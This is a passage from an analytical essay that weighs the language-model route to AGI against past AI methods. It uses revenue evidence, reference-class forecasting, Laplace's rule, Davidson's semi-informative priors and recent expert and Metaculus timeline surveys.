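None of these figures is audited. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so $70 billion would mean OpenAI took in about $5.8 billion in a month. The annualised figure is not the past year's revenue, and it leaves out costs. Audited accounts would show whether revenue exceeds the cost of serving customers and training the next model.

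XCON's savings also differ from OpenAI's revenue in that they measure what DEC gained by using the program, not what customers pay for a product. The closer equivalent to DEC's savings is language models' effect on customers' profits, for which the evidence is weaker. McKinsey, in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent.

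Adoption figures vary widely. According to Senator, 78 per cent of organisations used AI for at least one function by the time he wrote, but one study found that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) uses a Census survey of American firms in which adoption rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. The surveys presumably cover different kinds of firm and define use differently.

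A good tool can have little effect on profits if it speeds up only part of a job. Senator points out that medical expert systems didn't benefit doctors much because diagnosis is a small part of their work. If diagnosis takes 20 per cent of a doctor's time, a program that does all of it instantly lets the doctor see at most 25 per cent more patients, since 1/0.8 is 1.25. Programmers may face a similar limit. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

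### Whether wide use is evidence of generality

Defenders of the language-model bet can reply that XCON earned its money from one task at one company, whereas programmers, lawyers, teachers and office workers all pay for the same language models. On this view, the variety of customers matters more than total revenue.

Expert systems as a group also served many industries, but developers had to build a new rule base for each, and customers refused to pay for the shell, the general part, by itself. Customers do pay for a general-purpose chatbot. This commercial difference between the two methods is consistent with the breadth that language models show in tests.

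A product can sell to every occupation without being able to do every occupation's work. Accountants, biologists and shopkeepers all use spreadsheets, but spreadsheets are not close to general intelligence, because their users decide what to calculate and whether the answer makes sense. Language models do much more of the work, but their users still often supply the goal and the background and check the result.

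Sales are harder to interpret because developers buy expert tasks to train their models. If lawyers pay for a model after its developer has bought thousands of legal tasks, the revenue may result from that training rather than from general ability. Revenue would be better evidence of generality if it came from whole jobs that models completed without help, in occupations for which the developer had bought no training material. The published totals don't separate such revenue from the rest.

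### The gap between revenue and wages

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel uses revenue as evidence against the claim that AGI is near. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If models could do the same work, he argues, companies would gladly spend trillions on them. He puts AI laboratories' revenue four orders of magnitude below those wages and concludes that models still lack the abilities those jobs require.

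The gap between revenue and wages was smaller than that. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $29 billion at the end of 2025, and a wage bill of, say, $30 trillion is about 1,000 times as large, or three orders of magnitude. If the 2026 reports are right, their combined revenue has since reached about $135 billion, and the wage bill is now a little over 200 times as large. Patel expected models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and revenue seems to be growing faster than that.

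Patel also treats AI work as if it cost about as much as human work. Suppose models did half of all knowledge work, and competition between developers pushed the price down to 1 per cent of the wages they replaced. On a wage bill of $30 trillion, developers would earn $150 billion, which is close to the total reported now. Employers have not replaced half their office staff, but the same revenue could come from a modest tool sold at a high price or a very capable one sold cheaply. Patel is right that current models can't replace most knowledge workers, but the gap in revenue is a poor measure of how far they are from doing so.

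People who expect AGI sooner often answer Patel that companies take years to adopt any new technology. Patel calls this an excuse for abilities the models lack. He borrows an argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly without anyone redesigning it for them. Patel thinks an AI with human abilities should be even easier to hire, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer could copy a model already known to be good instead of risking a bad hire.

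XCON's first year at DEC suggests that both sides are partly right. After the program passed its test, DEC spent months deciding who would maintain it and how it would fit into the factories' routines. One factory found it less useful than expected. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and XCON added the missing parts, but the factory preferred to build what it could and ask the customer about the rest. XCON was doing what its designers had intended, so that delay came from the organisation.

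But XCON also had faults that the test had missed. Between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. By McDermott's account, around three-fifths of the problems came from errors or gaps in the program's rules and component data, so about a quarter of all orders exposed a fault in the program. Managers had expected it to get at least 90 per cent of orders right. An outside observer would have had difficulty telling whether XCON was being adopted slowly or lacked the ability to do the job.

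Patel's comparison works best for a finished AGI, which could do much of the work of fitting itself into a company. Even then, a hospital would need to know who was liable for its mistakes, just as skilled immigrant doctors often have to wait for a licence. Current models are far from that case, and both explanations probably apply to them. New companies would be a useful test because they have no old routines to change. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, those built around language models should need far fewer employees than their competitors for most kinds of office work. If they still hire people for the same jobs, the models probably can't do them.

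### How the boom could end

Senator describes three ways a boom in a technology can end. The first is disillusionment, in which expectations were too high, so funding dries up, companies cancel pilot projects and researchers avoid the term AI in their proposals. He thinks this happened to expert systems. The second is realism, in which the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology is good for and make it one component of larger systems. The third is explosion, in which the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. Senator hopes for realism with language models but doesn't rule out explosion.

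A stock-market crash could happen before any of these outcomes. Internet shares collapsed after the hype of the late 1990s, but the internet still went on to change most industries. Expert systems lost their reputation while XCON was still configuring computers.

Investors lose money when results fall short of what they paid for, even if the results are good. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $70 billion orders enough chips to serve $140 billion in revenue the following year, but revenue reaches only $100 billion. The company has grown by 43 per cent, and its models may have improved as much as anybody predicted, but it might not be able to repay its lenders. Competition could also ruin a developer whose models work well. Patel observes that rivals have quickly caught up with every lead so far. If that continues, customers may get most of the benefit through low prices while developers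 earn little.

A crash would be evidence against the method if it followed disappointing technical results, for example if developers trained a new model in the same way with far more compute and it was no better. A crash caused by high interest rates or too many data centres would not be evidence against the method, but it could still delay the outcome of the bet because developers would have less money for larger training runs.

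The supply of hardware would probably recover better from a downturn than it did in the 1980s. Manufacturers made the specialized workstations for expert systems in small numbers and sold them mainly to research laboratories. Today's AI chips come from some of the world's richest companies, above all Nvidia, and work alongside ordinary computing equipment. If a developer went bankrupt, its creditors could sell or rent out the chips, and another company could use them to continue training.

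## Which reference class fits the language-model bet

Expert systems, Cyc, ICOT's machines and the early speech recognisers all fell short of general ability, but for different reasons. Anyone using them to forecast how language models will turn out has to decide which are similar enough to count.

| Case | Input scaled | Returns measured beforehand? | Knowledge learned? | Breadth of transfer | Why it stopped short | Is that cause present in language models? |
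|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Hand-written assertions | No | No | Little shown in public | Slow manual entry, and no take-off into learning | Manual entry only in part, for expert tasks |
| Fifth Generation | Inferences per second | For speed, not ability | No | Little | Speed supplied no knowledge | No, though a measured number can still be the wrong one |
| MYCIN and XCON | If-then rules | No | No | Almost none | No help outside the rules, and growing upkeep | In a weaker form |
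| Early speech and translation systems | Recordings and text | In part | Yes | Narrow | Tables of counts could not generalise | Mostly not |
| Language models | Text, model size, compute, then checked tasks | For loss and some abilities | Mostly | Broad | Still improving | – |

Of the past cases, only Cyc was clearly a scaling bet in the strict sense. All the cases are useful for studying how a method reaches its limits, but Cyc is the only one in the table that certainly belongs in a count of how often a promise of AGI came true.

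### Forecasting from similar cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped a team of academics and teachers in Israel write a curriculum for a new school subject. Flyvbjerg (2006) recounts in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the members wrote down how long they still needed, and their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had done, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. He saw no reason to expect this team to do better. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but schools hardly used the curriculum.

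The first estimates took what Kahneman and Dan Lovallo call the inside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), they argue that people treat the problem in front of them as unique, predict from their own plans, and neglect the statistics of the past. In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster instead chooses a class of similar past projects, finds out how often each outcome occurred, and places the new project in that distribution. In the simplest case, choosing the class is the only judgment required because, as Collins points out in *The outside view*, the output equals the input. If similar projects took eight years on average, the forecast is eight years.

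Railways suit this method because so many have been built. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects on average cost 44.7 per cent more and carried 51.4 per cent fewer passengers than forecast. He accepts that a suitable class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. He also accepts that precedent may fail to predict an outcome more extreme than any before it, and AGI would be such an outcome.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 studies of the method and found generally positive but mixed results. A reference class needs enough projects for reliable statistics, but the projects must also be similar enough to compare. In one of the studies, the method outperformed two other methods only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. For fusion power plants, which have no precedent, another study recommended using other projects of similar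 novelty and complexity. Forecasters of AGI also have to rely on such substitutes.

Cantarelli and colleagues also describe a drawback of relying on the record. In a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, this method would have stopped some bad projects but also some that were worth building. Similarly, dismissing every ambitious claim about AI would be right most of the time but wrong about the case that mattered most.

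Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among reference classes the reference class problem. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the classes of smokers, runners and 60-year-olds, and each has a different death rate. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that people who define probability as a degree of belief face their own version of the problem, just as those who define it as a frequency do. A forecaster therefore can't avoid it by calling the probability a personal judgment. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once but can't solve it for an individual case, and the language-model bet is an individual case.

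People arguing about AI often don't use a reference class at all. They say "the outside view" when they mean extending a trend, deferring to a survey, correcting for other people's enthusiasm, or feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. Some of these may be sensible, but the evidence for using reference classes doesn't support them. "AI has always been overhyped" becomes a reference-class forecast only when somebody lists the cases and says what happened in each.

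### Every claim that a current method would reach AGI

Sceptics usually compare the language-model bet with all past claims that an existing method would lead to AGI, none of which has come true. Taken literally, a base rate of zero would make success impossible, so forecasters often use Laplace's rule of succession. It starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Failures then shift belief towards the lower rates. A success rate of 50 per cent would produce five failures in a row only 3 per cent of the time, whereas 10 per cent would do so 59 per cent of the time. Averaging over all the rates after n failures and no successes gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success.

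| What counts as a failure | n | Chance for the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc | 1 | 33% |
| Four of Lenat's dated forecasts for Cyc | 4 | 17% |
| Early logic programs, perceptrons, expert systems, the Fifth Generation and Cyc | 5 | 14% |
| Ten separate programmes or predictions | 10 | 8% |

The answer varies fourfold depending on how we count the same history. The five-method list already favours the sceptics, because it includes projects whose builders never promised AGI. Reaching ten requires splitting methods into separate projects, which isn't legitimate if those projects failed for the same reason. For example, ten expert systems that all failed on cases outside their rules should count as closer to one failure than ten.

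The absence of any success is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every attempt to build something new fails until the first one succeeds. The record of powered aeroplanes looked just as bad in 1902, though those failures were still evidence that the problem was hard.

Laplace's rule also assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success. One way to check this is to see whether the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. Cyc, the expert systems and ICOT's programs all relied on hand-written knowledge and had little breadth, and language models differ from them on both counts. These differences are large enough that the comparison is closer to analogy than to statistics, so 14 per cent is better treated as a rough starting point than as a measured rate.

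### Three other classes

Learned methods whose returns to scale were measured are a closer match. This class includes statistical speech recognisers, phrase-based translation and the neural networks that Hestness and colleagues tested on images, speech and text. The older methods improved along a fairly regular curve until their design limited them, and then another learned method did better with the same data. A forecaster using this class would expect language models to keep improving on the tasks people measure until a different kind of learning system eventually outperforms them.

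That forecast has held up well so far. But nobody built a speech recogniser to become generally intelligent, so the class contains no successes or failures at reaching AGI. The class also provides little evidence about when a limit will appear, since Banko and Brill's curve showed no sign of one.

Defenders of scaling may prefer the class of large engineering efforts that followed a measured trend. Chip makers kept fitting more transistors onto a chip for decades, often after predictions that they would soon have to stop. ICOT also reached its target for inferences per second. Based on these cases, one would expect developers to achieve much of the compute growth they plan, though probably later and at greater cost than they say. Kahneman's team took roughly three to five times as long as its members had estimated. If AI developers were equally optimistic, work they promised in three years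 would take ten to sixteen.

The multiplier depends heavily on which projects go into the class. Cantarelli and colleagues cite average cost overruns ranging from 1 to 238 per cent across 25 types of project. Railway planners also know that trains will run on the finished line, whereas no AI developer knows that a model with a given loss or amount of compute will be an AGI, and no multiplier can correct for that difference.

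Investment booms are the class most often in the news. Senator counts two AI winters, or periods of scarce funding. The first ran from the mid-1970s to 1980, after logic proved inadequate for real-world problems, and the second from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. He also describes the five stages that the economist Hyman Minsky identified in financial bubbles: displacement, boom, euphoria, profit-taking and panic. Judging by this history, a fall in funding is quite likely, and it might last six or seven years.

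However, this class can help forecast only whether developers will run short of money, and so how long AGI might be delayed. It can't help forecast whether the method would produce AGI if the money lasted.

No single reference class fits the whole bet. The record of learned methods is the best guide to measured performance over the next few years, and the record of booms is the best guide to funding. For AGI itself, the only class available is the sceptics', which is small and mixed, and its cases are easy to count in different ways.

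### Scaling that worked

A list of "AI methods that were supposed to scale and didn't" is also selective, because its cases were chosen by their outcome. Cantarelli and colleagues report advice to collect a large pool of cases and then choose among them by stated criteria, because people otherwise pick too few cases or ones that favour their view.

Chess, Go and image recognition, which Sutton counts as victories for computation, belong in the larger pool. If we count them as successes alongside the five failures, the pool has three successes in eight attempts. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at (s + 1)/(n + 2) for s successes in n attempts, which here is 40 per cent.

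But 40 per cent would be the chance that a scaled method does what its builders wanted, and these builders wanted something much narrower than AGI. Chess can count as either a success or a failure. Many early AI researchers thought a program that played chess well would have captured something central to human intelligence. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it succeeded completely at chess but did not bring the general intelligence that the theory had predicted. Sceptics can fairly ask whether the tests that language models now pass will also prove to be poor evidence of general intelligence.

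A case can move from failure to success over time, as perceptrons arguably have since the 1970s. The pool must also be missing many forgotten failures, since few histories cover methods that never worked well enough to attract funding. These missing failures make the record look too good, while leaving out successes makes it look too bad, and there is no reliable way to tell which error is larger.

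### Adjusting for what is new

A forecaster can begin with a rough class and then adjust for the ways in which the new case differs. Bayes's rule does this most simply with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the bet will succeed than if it will fail. Five failures give a 1/7 chance of success, or odds of 1 to 6.

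Suppose, to illustrate the method, that measured returns have a ratio of 2, learned knowledge 2 and broad transfer 3. Their product is 12, so the odds become 12 to 6 and the chance rises from 14 to 67 per cent. These ratios are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones from data because there are no successful AGI bets to compare with the failures.

This calculation is wrong even if every ratio is right, because it treats the three features as independent when they tend to occur together. A system that learns from data can train on a little or a lot, which makes its returns easy to measure, and the speech systems of the 1990s and 2000s already had both features. Much of the transfer in language models comes from learning from text about nearly everything. Once a forecaster has counted the learning, the other two features are less surprising and deserve smaller ratios. If measured returns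 then contribute a factor of only 1.2, and transfer a factor of 2, the product is 2 × 1.2 × 2 = 4.8. At the extreme, all three might be signs of a single advantage worth a factor of 3.

| Failures counted | Starting chance | One advantage (×3) | Overlapping features (×4.8) | Features treated as independent (×12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 60% | 71% | 86% |
| 5 | 14% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| 10 | 8% | 21% | 30% | 52% |

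The same facts can yield 21 per cent or 86 per cent with correct arithmetic. Treating the features as independent affects the result about as much as the choice of how to count the failures. In the middle row, assuming independence changes the bet from more likely to fail to more likely to succeed.

The same caution applies to evidence against the bet. If developers' reliance on hired experts is half as likely in a bet that will succeed as in one that will fail, its ratio of 0.5 would lower the middle figure from 44 to 29 per cent. A sceptic who then multiplied by another 0.5 for weak learning on the job would be counting much the same problem twice, since developers hire experts largely because their models don't learn enough on the job.

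A forecaster might also count a fact twice in a subtler way. They might remove Cyc from the list of failures because language models don't depend on manual entry, and then double the odds because language models learn their knowledge. Both adjustments rest on the same difference, and a forecaster can use it only once, either to choose the reference class or to update the odds.

### Counting years instead of bets

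In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort the field received each year and that AGI has not arrived. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This approach does not require a list of past bets.

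If each calendar year is a trial, there had been 64 failures by 2020. Laplace's rule then gives AGI a chance of 16/(64 + 16 + 1), or about 20 per cent, of arriving in the 16 years to 2036. Davidson thinks this is too high because the rule starts with a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year. In 1956, the rule would have given a 91 per cent chance of success within a decade.

He therefore chooses the first year's chance separately. If it is 1/X, his preferred version implies about a 50 per cent chance within the first X years. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next m years works out at

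m / (X − 1 + n + m)

With X at 300, the chance by 2036 is 16/379, or 4 per cent. To choose X, Davidson looked at other classes, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He favours values between 100 and 1,000.

The result also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson repeated the calculation, defining a trial as a percentage increase in either total researcher-years or the compute used for the largest AI systems. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036, with the first-trial probability increasing from left to right. The last column also changes the assumed start of serious effort to 2000.

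| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Defining trials by growth in compute gives higher probabilities because compute was growing so fast that many trials would fall within a few years. The central compute estimate also gives half its weight to a start date when people could first afford enough computation to run a human brain. On that view, the failures of the 1980s are weak evidence, since Cyc and ICOT's programs ran on machines that may have been far too small for any method to succeed. Davidson weighed the versions together and settled on about 8 per cent by 2036, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 per cent.

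Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the model gives every trial the same unknown chance of success. A commenter on a copy of that article, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objects that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" for AGI, or to base later probabilities on one, and calls the method "useless". Davidson defends the trials as a convenient way to spread belief over how much effort AGI might need, and says they needn't be literally real. He argues that a different framework with similar inputs would give similar results.

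That defence is reasonable, but it confirms that the result depends mostly on the inputs. Davidson found that the first-trial probability matters more than any other input, and that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence for a very low chance by 2036. He also deliberately ignored how close any particular system has come. His 8 per cent is an estimate for someone who has learned nothing since 1956 except that AGI has not arrived. It takes no account of language models, so it is a starting point for a forecast about them and shouldn't be quoted as one.

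### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts of AGI differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked them in April and May when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the professional.

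The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047. People often quote 2050 without mentioning that it assumes the event happens. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80 per cent gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s.

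Users of the forecasting website Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, as of February 2026 they gave it a 25 per cent chance by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. In 2020 their median forecast was 50 years away. By late July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed a forecast of October 2032. Metaculus's definition of AGI is stricter than the institute's in requiring robotic abilities, but looser in not requiring long independent projects or new scientific insights. Part of the gap between 2032 and 2050 therefore comes from the different definitions.

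FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares how the forecasts of 15 people and groups changed between 2023 and April 2026. Among them are Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. The project's forecasters rely much more on trends in AI than on the history of earlier methods. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) puts the doubling time for the length of task that models can complete at 4 to 4.5 months. The title of FutureSearch's article refers to all cognitive labour, but its chart caption refers to most of it, and the last few per cent of tasks could take many years to automate.

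Experts also disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same panel, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, the great majority of forecasts fell far short of claims by the heads of AI companies that superintelligence was imminent.

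Near-term forecasts offer some evidence about whose method works better. When the spring survey opened, METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. At the AI Futures Project's doubling time, going from Mythos Preview's time horizon to eight hours would take about six months.

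Mathematics may provide a second example. In 2025 the median expert in Murphy and colleagues' paper gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions that includes the Riemann Hypothesis. If mathematicians confirm the proof credited to Claude and Levent Alpoge, AI will have done so about a year after the paper appeared.

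Both examples support forecasting from measured trends rather than from AI's past disappointments, at least for tasks that a program can check. They are weaker evidence about when AGI might arrive, because the institute's definition also covers work in management, teaching and law, where nobody has a comparable trend to extend.
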